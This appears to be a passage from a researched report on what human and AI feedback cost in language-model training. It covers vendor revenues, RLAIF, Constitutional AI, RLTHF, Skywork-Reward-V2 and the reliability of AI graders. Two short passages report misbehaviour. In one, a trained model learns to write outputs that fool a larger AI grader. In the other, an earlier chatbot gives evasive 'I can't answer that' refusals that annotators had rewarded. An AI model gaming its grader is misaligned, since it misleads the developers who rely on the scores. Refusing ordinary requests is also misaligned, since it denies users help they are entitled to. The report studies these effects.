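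Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 per example. MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using about $500,000 of computing. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. A smaller project, SkyRL-SQL, trained a model to write database queries using 600 examples and $360 of computing. At the same price, its examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing in both cases at $10 per example. But MiniMax did not publish its labelling costs, and the $14 million is what the examples would have cost if people had labelled them all. SkyRL-SQL's $360 covers only the last stage of training, since nobody could pretrain a language model for that amount.

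Company accounts offer a better test. Epoch AI's breakdown of three developers' 2025 spending has no separate line for human data, so any such spending outside the computing budget must be in the second row of this table.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
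| Staff and all other costs except computing | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |
| Second row as a share of the first | 71% | 94% | 66% |

Even if these companies had spent nothing on salaries or rent, human data would have cost less than research computing at all three. The Anthropic column is the least certain because it relies on press reports and on Epoch AI's assumption that all of the $4.1 billion reported for training models went on computing. The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their IPO documents. MiniMax's supposed $14 million of labelling would be about a tenth of what it spent on research computing in the period.

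### What the data firms earn

Spending has grown a great deal since Zhu and Kang's estimate. The table shows annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The figures for Mercor come from SiliconANGLE (2025) and Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). The figures for Handshake come from The Information, and the estimate for Surge comes from Kourabi and Patel.

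| Company | Earlier annualised revenue | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $100 million (March 2025), over $450 million (September 2025) | Over $2 billion (June 2026) |
| Handshake, AI training only | $550 million (January 2026) | Nearly $1 billion (later in 2026) |
| Surge AI | Not given | Close to $1 billion (January 2026) |

Annualised figures make a fast-growing company look larger than its sales so far would suggest. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91% of the revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among Mercor's biggest customers.

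Some of this growth came from business that Scale AI lost. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, and several other laboratories largely stopped using it because they did not want Meta to see what data they ordered. But Mercor and Handshake kept growing in 2026, well after that, so demand for expert work was still rising.

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. A laboratory therefore pays roughly $1.50 for each dollar a contractor earns, so a lawyer earning $150 an hour would cost it about $225 an hour. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. If it does, less than half of what laboratories spend there will pay for experts' time.

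Laboratories are also trying to spend less per item. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team, which would let it avoid paying the vendors' margins. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, and Kourabi and Patel think it wants many vendors to compete so that prices fall.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast in which OpenAI's annual cost of acquiring training data falls from $500 million to $200 million towards the end of the decade. The same documents list OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $4 billion, far below the actual figure, so the forecast probably dates from 2024. It is weak evidence about current plans, especially now that a single vendor with OpenAI among its main customers takes in more than $500 million in half a year.

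Estimates of the whole market vary widely. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from December 2025, says there are no good statistics. It gives a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion for 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. A later estimate, which excludes laboratories' in-house work, is about $7 billion a year. Chinese laboratories account for a modest part. The six biggest spend about $500 million a year with US labelling firms, according to a Forbes report that EconoTimes summarises in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

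AI laboratories spend much more on computing than on data vendors. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If Anthropic kept spending at that rate, the two companies together would spend about $90 billion a year, and the $7 billion that all laboratories pay data vendors would be 8% of that. These computing budgets include running the models for customers. For research alone, Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI in 2026. They compare this with a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and conclude that spending on computing will still be far larger than spending on environments.

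In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the application in detail and put the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. His ten main points include no figure for human data.

### A hundred billion dollars a year

The boldest forecast comes from Will Depue, who has worked at OpenAI. In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), he predicts that laboratories will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. The $7 billion above is his estimate of what vendors receive now.

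Depue starts from the observation that models improve when developers increase model size and training data together. The internet supplied that data almost free, but it holds only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and does not grow fast enough. Reinforcement learning added a new source, mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, but laboratories are now running short of hard ones. Much of what professionals know is in private files or in their heads. Depue argues that even a far more efficient learning method can't recover information that nobody recorded.

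He also thinks additional data becomes more valuable as models improve. A dataset that raises a system's performance by one percentage point may be worth little when the system can do half a job. If the same improvement takes the system from 99% of the job to 100%, an employer can automate the whole job, and the developer can justify a much higher price. Foody (2026) similarly writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Foody is the chief executive of Mercor, which is now looking for customers beyond the laboratories and expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

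Depue's point about missing information is strong, and more computing does not supply that information. It is less clear why data budgets should approach the size of computing budgets. He reasons that the two inputs are equally important, but equally necessary inputs can have very different prices. He himself forecasts that the world will spend trillions on computing and hundreds of billions on data, which would put data spending closer to a tenth of computing spending than to parity.

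Growth from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years is a 14-fold increase, or about 94% a year. Mercor told investors that it expected annualised revenue to rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion at the end of 2026, which is almost exactly that pace, but the whole industry would have to sustain it until 2030. Spending on computing is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that it triples each year at OpenAI and quadruples at Anthropic. If both trends held, Depue's forecast would come true, but data would take a smaller share of the budget each year.

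Expert annotators would also receive only part of the $100 billion. Depue's figure includes licences for private archives, purchases of whole companies for their data, and projects like Anthropic's scanning of books. Much of that money would go to the owners of existing records.

### Mechanize's prediction a year later

Erdil and colleagues' prediction covered the year to August 2026. They were right that laboratories would spend much more on tasks and that some tasks would sell for thousands of dollars, but the typical price seems to have been lower than they expected. The geometric midpoint of Barber and Denain's range is about $630, which is close to the $500 that Erdil and colleagues considered appropriate in August 2025 and about a quarter of the $2,400 they expected a year later. The interviews took place before the year ended, so prices may have risen since, and exclusive deals could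 already have reached a few thousand dollars. On the other hand, a tenfold correction like Greenblatt's would put the average near $240, at the bottom of the range.

Their prediction about who would make the tasks was less accurate. Laboratories are building in-house teams, as predicted, but the market has also grown through contractors hired for individual projects. Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network. Laboratories are spending more on expert work overall while pushing for a lower price per piece.

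## The view that AI feedback can replace most human labels

Developers who find human judgements too expensive can have a model make most of them. Supporters argue that this removes the main reason costs rise with difficulty, which is the hourly rate of experts. A developer pays the same price per word whether the model reads a legal memo or a chatbot reply. A model can also compare the newest outputs as soon as they exist, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a vendor's weekly batch.

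### How a model's verdict trains another model

In the basic method, a developer shows an AI grader a prompt and two outputs and asks which is better, sometimes with written principles to judge by. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 answer "1" or "2" and recorded the probability it gave to each, such as 60% and 40%. They asked twice, swapped the order of the outputs the second time, and averaged the results, because models tend to favour whichever output is in a particular position. On summaries, the largest version of PaLM 2 picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. Having the grader write out its reasoning first generally made it agree with people more often.

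The remaining steps can follow RLHF. The developer fits a reward model to the verdicts, but the reward model now has to match a probability instead of a definite choice. If the grader gives output A a probability of a, the developer minimises the average of

−[a × log P + (1 − a) × log(1 − P)]

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). As Liu and colleagues describe it, the grader's probability stands in for the probability that a person would prefer A. The outcome depends on how closely the two match and on how the difference affects training.

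A developer can also do without the reward model. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF. The grader rates every output from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is based on the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the grader gives a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, for example, the score is 7.4. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1. This method avoids having a reward model that goes out of date as the language model changes. When they used the same small grader to train a reward model and to give rewards directly, people preferred the summaries from the direct method 60% of the time.

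### From harmless chatbots to general use

AI feedback began with a narrower aim than replacing most human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot at Anthropic to handle harmful requests well without human labels for harmful replies. Instead of collecting those labels, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called the "constitution". One was to prefer the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

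In the first stage of training, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised its own answer under a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt, and the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model wrote two replies to each prompt, and an AI grader chose the less harmful one under a randomly chosen principle. The team trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the comparisons.

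Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot more harmless than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The older chatbot often replied "I can't answer that", because annotators had rewarded such replies. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because the team told these crowdworkers, but not the earlier annotators, to prefer replies that engaged with the request. Still, AI feedback had a practical advantage, since the team could change its aim by rewriting a principle instead of collecting new human labels. With too much training, however, the new chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

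Lee and colleagues compared AI and human feedback with everything else equal, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They used three tasks and had people judge the results.

| Task and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
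| Harmless dialogue: share of replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. Their best AI grader agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs, while annotators agree with each other on 73 to 77%. This comparison favors the grader, because the team tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been confident, which are presumably easier. The effect of model size is more encouraging for supporters. Agreement rose from 63% with the smallest PaLM 2 to 78% with the largest, and today's models are far more capable than either.

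AI feedback is now routine. According to Lambert, developers first used it to replace preference labels, then to evaluate finished models and to score work against rubrics. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a grader built from Qwen3, an open model with 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA used the same kind of grader in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The grader writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two outputs, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them.

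### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues gave both methods equal numbers of labels, but a developer with a fixed budget can buy far more AI labels than human ones. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the two at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

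The human comparisons came from existing datasets. Banerjee and colleagues priced them at $1.30 each, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 examples. For the synthetic comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both sides of a conversation, with a random persona for the user and two versions of the final reply. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the two versions 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. For summaries, the smaller model wrote a post and two summaries of it. A synthetic comparison cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation.

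The team fine-tuned each base model on the preferred outputs, then used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a reward model. For a chosen output C and a rejected output R, it makes the following probability as high as possible:

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(π(C)/π₀(C)) − log(π(R)/π₀(R))]))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β × log(π/π₀) in place of the reward model's score, where π₀ is the fine-tuned model before this last step.

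The budgets for both human and synthetic data were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, with an additional budget of $13,000 for human data. At the prices for helpfulness, one human comparison costs the same as 127 synthetic ones, a figure Banerjee and colleagues round to 130. The table applies these prices to a budget of $13,000.

| Share spent on people | Human comparisons | Synthetic comparisons | Synthetic per human comparison |
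|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 12,700 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 63,700 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 127,500 | 14 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 637,300 | 127 |

The team measured success by win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which an AI grader preferred the trained model's output to a reference answer. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. The win rate then levelled off for Llama and Qwen, but for Olmo it fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. The same budgets bought between 76 and 769 human comparisons, which barely improved the models. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

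On summarisation, synthetic data produced most of its gain within the first $100, and human data never matched it. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Small amounts of human data lowered Qwen's win rate, from 41% before training to 20% at $300, and it took about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to recover. In an extra test, $15,600 of human data raised Qwen's win rate to 53%, still well below its peak with synthetic data.

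Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and AI labels did not help. They divided $13,000 in several ways, spending 95 to 99% on human data. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56% with every mixture, lower than with either source alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones.

The human datasets differed greatly in quality. The helpfulness results above come from HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared chatbot replies under explicit guidelines. Another dataset inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. "Human data" can include labels that people gave for other purposes, so a developer who uses someone else's dataset has to check how people produced the labels.

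### How far the result reaches

The top budget in this experiment is tiny for a large laboratory. A six-week data contract might cost $500,000, which would buy about 385,000 comparisons at $1.30 each, or 38 times as many as Banerjee and colleagues tested. With that much money, how good the model eventually becomes matters more than how quickly it improves. On helpfulness, human data was still improving the models when synthetic data had stopped. The results are therefore encouraging for a university group with $400, but they give a rich laboratory some reason to keep buying human comparisons.

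The ceiling on synthetic data may not be fixed, however. One small model wrote all the data, and Banerjee and colleagues think a stronger one could raise the ceiling or reach it at a different cost. The models they trained were also small, and they used a light form of fine-tuning that changes relatively few parameters. Frontier models might respond differently to either kind of data.

An AI grader also picked the winners. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that using the same family of graders for training and evaluation makes the test circular. Banerjee and colleagues avoided this by labelling with a Qwen model and evaluating with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Two of the researchers also judged 50 of the test comparisons for each task, and a second AI grader judged a much larger sample. The table gives their agreement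 rates, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First person and gpt-oss-20b | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
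| Second person and gpt-oss-20b | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| gpt-oss-20b and the second AI grader | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

The grader agreed with each person roughly as often as the two people agreed with each other. But with only 50 comparisons, each rate involving a person could be off by 11 to 14 percentage points. The two people also agreed so little on summaries that their judgments are a weak standard for checking a grader. The team ran this check only on the grader that scored the results. For Qwen-3-32B, whose verdicts trained the models, they report that on average 92% of its votes on helpfulness and 88% on summaries matched its own majority, but a grader can be that consistent and still prefer the wrong output.

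The grader's instructions may explain part of the gap on summaries. Banerjee and colleagues told the grader to prioritize conciseness and correct format, and to ignore whether a summary read as if a person had written it. Models trained on human comparisons wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic data. Some of the longer summaries may have lost because of their length to shorter ones that ordinary readers would not have preferred.

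Both tasks are easy, and $1.30 is a crowdworker's price. Expert judgement would make the price gap much wider. Suppose that a legal memo and its source documents come to 50,000 tokens, and that a developer has Qwen-3-32B judge them 32 times, writing 1,000 tokens each time. At the July 2026 prices that Banerjee and colleagues used, this costs

32 × (50,000 × $0.29 + 1,000 × $0.59) / 1,000,000 = $0.48

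The lawyers' judgement in the earlier example cost $1,671, about 3,500 times as much as using Qwen-3-32B. Even a model 50 times as expensive would do the job for $24.

AI feedback has its biggest price advantage where human judgement is most expensive, but a grader that agrees with crowdworkers about summaries may not recognise a bad legal argument. In his blog post *The Economics of Alignment*, Sarr (2025) puts experts at $5 to $50 per comparison and rare specialists at $100 or more. He asserts that a capable model can judge at expert level in every field, at the same computing cost in each, but he offers no evidence for this and acknowledges that his analysis compares costs and not quality. Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. GDPval's AI grader agreed with experts less often than they agreed with each other,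 which supports that view.

### The human judgements inside an AI grader

AI graders are trained partly on the kind of human labels they are supposed to replace. NVIDIA trained the grader for Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3 (the same human-labeled dataset that Banerjee and colleagues used), some synthetic safety data, and votes from a public site where people compare chatbots. A price of one or two cents per verdict includes the computing but not the cost of collecting such data again.

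Supporters can reply that reusing human comparisons is what makes the method economical. At $1.30 each, the roughly 18,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3 would cost $23,400 to replace. Spread over ten million verdicts, that adds less than a quarter of a cent to each. Reuse works as long as the old judgements still apply to the new outputs. Comparisons of everyday chatbot replies are little help in judging legal memos, so a developer who wants a grader for legal work may have to pay lawyers first. Yang and colleagues argue that when people stop labelling, human intent moves into the graders, the objectives and the occasional independent checks.

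The old judgements can also stop applying during training, just as they can with an ordinary reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested this with small models. A grader trained to reason before its verdict first raised the language model's Elo rating to 803, but the rating fell to 501 with further training. By then, the same kind of grader without special training had produced a model rated 542. A grader trained to answer without reasoning kept its lead throughout and reached a peak of 961. The most accurate grader on a fixed test was not necessarily the best one to train against.

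More capable AI graders help, but models can still learn to fool them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training with graders that reason produced stronger models, but an 8-billion-parameter model could still learn to write outputs that fooled the much larger GPT-4.1.

Developers can sometimes catch a decline in a model's replies cheaply. In the fixed-budget experiment, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell as the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, and counting unfinished replies requires neither a person nor an AI grader. Other kinds of decline are harder to see, and someone independent of the grader has to look for them.

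### Paying for computing instead of people

Yang and colleagues point out that "reducing annotation cost can increase inference and interaction cost", where inference means running a trained model. In the fixed-budget experiment, the full set of about 105,000 synthetic comparisons for helpfulness cost $1,068. Writing the conversations cost $16, and judging them, with 32 votes per pair, cost $1,053. With one vote per pair, the total would have been about $48, or a twentieth of a cent per comparison. In the cost formula, k is now the number of times a model judges each item, so more careful judging means paying for more computing.

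The number of comparisons can grow quickly when a grader compares every pair of attempts at the same prompt, as NVIDIA's did for Nemotron-Cascade 2. A training step with 128 prompts and 16 attempts at each, the sizes that NVIDIA gives for Nemotron 3 Nano, would need 15,360 comparisons, because 16 attempts form 120 pairs. At $1.30 per comparison, human labels for that step would cost about $20,000. At the price of a single Qwen-3-32B vote in the fixed-budget experiment, AI labels would cost about $5, though NVIDIA's larger grader would cost more.

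However, no developer would buy 15,360 human comparisons per step. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores each of the 2,048 attempts once, without writing anything. A grader that writes out its reasoning for every pair uses much more computing, so developers save on annotators but spend more on training. Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating attempts on tasks near the limit of what the model can do and stopping uninformative attempts early. They also want researchers to report how much computing each improvement took, since a comparison of labelling costs alone leaves it out.

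### Using human labels to correct the grader

Most supporters of AI feedback still want some human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes using a small amount of reliable human data to correct a large amount of biased AI data. In the mixtures that failed in the fixed-budget experiment, by contrast, the training treated both kinds of label alike. Suppose an AI grader prefers the longer of two answers 70% of the time, while people prefer it 55% of the time. Adding human labels to a much larger set of AI labels leaves most of that bias in place. A correction uses the human labels to estimate how the grader's preferences differ from people's, then adjusts for that difference throughout the AI data.

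The amount of human work then depends on how precisely the developer needs to measure the bias, and no longer on the size of the training set. To estimate a single percentage such as that 55% to within three points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,070 labels:

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067

These would cost about $1,400 at crowdworkers' prices and $1.8 million at the price of the legal-memo judgement. The second figure is less than 1% of the $197 million that 118,000 such judgements would cost. A developer would have to repeat the exercise for other biases and other fields, and again as the model's outputs change. The correction also relies on the human labels being right, so it can't fix a mistake that the lawyers and the grader share.

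## The view that people should label only selected examples

An AI model can label most of the comparisons in a dataset, and people can label those it is likely to get wrong. Supporters of this approach argue that most human labels go to pairs that a model would have judged the same way. A developer that can find the other pairs could pay for a small number of human judgements and get data about as good as if people had judged every pair.

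### Why some comparisons teach more than others

Suppose a reward model gives output A a 98% chance of being preferred to output B in one pair and a 55% chance in another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score is 3.9 points higher than B's in the first pair and 0.2 points higher in the second. After a person judges both pairs, training adjusts the gap between the scores in each pair in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the output the person chose.

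| Predicted chance that A wins | Adjustment if the person picks A | Adjustment if the person picks B | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The label for the close pair changes the reward model about 13 times as much on average, although the developer pays the same for both labels.

This average assumes that the predictions are accurate. If people actually chose B half the time in pairs like the first, those labels would be as useful as labels for close pairs. A prediction near 50% can mean either that the reward model hasn't yet learned what people prefer, in which case a label helps, or that people are evenly split, in which case one more label is nearly random and adds little.

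Choosing which examples to label is called active learning. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise earlier methods for selecting the pairs of outputs with the most uncertain score gap. If output A leads output B by between 1 and 5 points, A is better even though the size of its lead is very uncertain. If the lead is between −0.2 and 0.4 points, the range is narrower but either output could be better, so a label is more useful. Their method prioritises pairs where the better output is uncertain, and it needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

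### How RLTHF looks for a model's mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a full procedure around this idea at Microsoft. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task and the criteria for a good answer.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
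3. The reward model scores the same pairs, and the developer ranks them by how far the output GPT-4o chose leads the one it rejected. A large lead means that the label fits the general pattern in the data. A small or negative lead means that the reward model could not reproduce a label it was trained on, which suggests a mistake.
4. The developer reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model, without asking anyone. People then label the next most suspicious pairs.
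5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the GPT-4o labels that look safest, then repeats the process from step 3.

Two sharp bends in the ranked scores set the boundaries. For example, if the upper bend is at a lead of 2 points, the developer treats labels above it as probably right and reverses those below −2.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies (161,000 training pairs) and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries (93,000). They worked on a random quarter of each dataset, added human labels for 4% of that quarter per round, and used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. In total, they used human labels for about 9,700 chatbot pairs (6% of the full dataset) and 6,500 summary pairs (7%). The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on chatbot replies and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries.

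The team then trained a small language model on each set of labels. An AI grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each trained model's outputs with those of the same model before this training.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, chatbot replies | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
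| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, each figure could be off by about 1.5 percentage points, so RLTHF's lead over full human labelling is slight. On chatbot replies, its lead over random selection is much clearer.

Choosing the right pairs was not enough by itself, because a few thousand corrections have little effect if the other mistakes stay in the data. The full method therefore repeats each human label four times in the training data and leaves out doubtful GPT-4o labels. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds with these two measures raised accuracy on chatbot replies from 75.0% to 87.7%, compared with only 75.8% without them.

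### Where the human labels came from

Xu and colleagues collected no new labels for this experiment. When RLTHF selected a pair, they looked up its label in the public dataset, whose labels they had already altered. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the altered labels as the correct answers throughout.

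The team's reason was that both datasets contain many human mistakes. Training on the altered labels did produce a better chatbot, with a win rate of 55.7% compared with 51.0% for the original labels. But the alteration made the test easier for RLTHF, which relies on a reward model to find mistakes, because it removed the cases where people's choices differed from what a reward model could learn. Preparing the answers also required a complete set of human labels, which a developer using the method to save money wouldn't have.

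Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human mistakes tend to occur among the hard pairs that RLTHF selects. In real use, people would therefore be least reliable on the pairs sent to them. The experiment shows that correcting selected labels works when the corrections are nearly always right, but not that 6% or 7% would be enough with real annotators.

### A small human set that guides millions of labels

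A larger project at the company Skywork AI used real annotators. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking them. More than 99% of the data included text written by models, and many of the original labels were unreliable.

In the first stage, people carefully labelled a "gold" set while AI graders labelled a larger "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair, they searched the unchecked data for similar pairs and had the AI graders label those, with related human-labelled examples in the prompt. They took more similar pairs when the reward model gave the human choice a lower probability, with one at 0.98, four at 0.55 and eight whenever the model was wrong. After eight rounds of this, the second stage checked the remaining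 tens of millions of pairs without people, using AI graders, the best reward model so far and another trained only on human-verified labels.

Unlike RLTHF, this approach located the reward model's weaknesses by comparing its judgments with human ones, so it could find mistakes that the reward model made with high confidence, provided the gold set contained similar cases.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. In a test of the first round, checking new data with AI graders alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while having people check it raised the score by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had written guidance, search engines and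 AI assistants improved it by 3.2. A developer that needs fewer labels can spend more on the quality of each one.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, although Liu, Zeng and colleagues say only that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. At their estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, 100,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000. Labelling all 26 million pairs by hand would cost $2.6 million to $18 million.

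Annotators started with pairs that had a fairly objective answer and little controversy, rather than concentrating on the hardest cases, and discarded pairs they could not decide. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes. The resulting reward models are weaker on difficult material. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 8 billion parameters. It chose the better answer in 94.0% of pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of fairly ordinary comparisons, but only 71.1% of pairs from JudgeBench, which tests difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-6 scored 92.5% on RewardBench and 93.1% on JudgeBench.

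### Learning more from each person

A developer can also have fewer people judge each item, which lowers k in the cost formula. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each answered on a scale from −5 to 5. They used answers from up to 20 of the workers to predict how the other 19 had answered.

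The simple method averaged the answers and adjusted the result towards a typical distribution. The alternative used a model trained on earlier questions to combine the answers. On the 11-point scale, the trained model needed 54% fewer people than the simple method to predict equally well. It needed 44% fewer when the team reduced the answers to five points, and almost as many people as the simple method when the answers were yes or no.

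Averaging wastes detail. When it is used to estimate how many people would answer 3 or higher, it treats an answer of 2 the same as an answer of −5, because both are below 3. A trained model can learn that an answer of 2 makes higher answers from other people more likely. Yes-or-no answers don't contain this kind of detail.

An ordinary preference comparison has only two possible answers, so a developer would gain something only by asking how much better one output is. The study also predicted a range of opinions, whereas the reader of a legal memo usually wants to know whether the argument is sound. And the trained model needs earlier questions that many people have answered, and those answers would be expensive to collect from lawyers.

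### When random selection does as well

Selecting examples doesn't always beat choosing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two while training models of up to 7 billion parameters on their own fresh outputs. Selection improved win rates little or not at all, and each cycle of choosing pairs of outputs and updating the model took about 20 times as long. Selection helped most clearly with one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability with random pairs but kept it with selected ones.

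This is weaker evidence against RLTHF than it first appears. AI judges supplied all the labels, so the experiment did not test human corrections to AI labels. The selection rule also took prompts the model was uncertain about, then chose the pairs with the largest score gaps, which by Zhao and Jun's reasoning already have a clear winner. Still, a developer should compare any selection rule with random sampling before paying for it.

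Another approach is to predict how well different divisions of labour between humans and AI would work. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes hybrid preference routing, which estimates how good a reward model would be if trained on various mixtures of human and AI labels, then chooses the most promising mixture. Its developers tested reward models and the selection of the best of several outputs, but not whether training a language model with the labels improves it.

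### Confident mistakes

Selecting examples by uncertainty misses the mistakes that a model makes with confidence. Li and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are by asking AI graders for a verdict and a probability. The table shows what would happen if people reviewed every verdict with confidence below 90% and corrected all the mistakes they reviewed.

| AI grader and benchmark | Verdicts that are wrong | Share of mistakes made with at least 90% confidence | Wrong verdicts left after review |
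|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, RewardBench | 7.5% | 41% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6, JudgeBench | 6.9% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, RewardBench | 5.7% | 53% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, JudgeBench | 12.6% | 68% | 8.6% |

Some of these may be errors in the benchmarks' own labels. Confidence was also useful in many cases. Li and colleagues accepted confident verdicts from JEV, a very cheap model that returns only probabilities, and passed the other 31% of pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

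The signal was much worse for long answers with no reference text to check them against. Three AI graders, including JEV, were right only 54% to 56% of the time when they looked for false statements in such answers, yet their average confidence was above 90%. Much professional writing also has no reference text.

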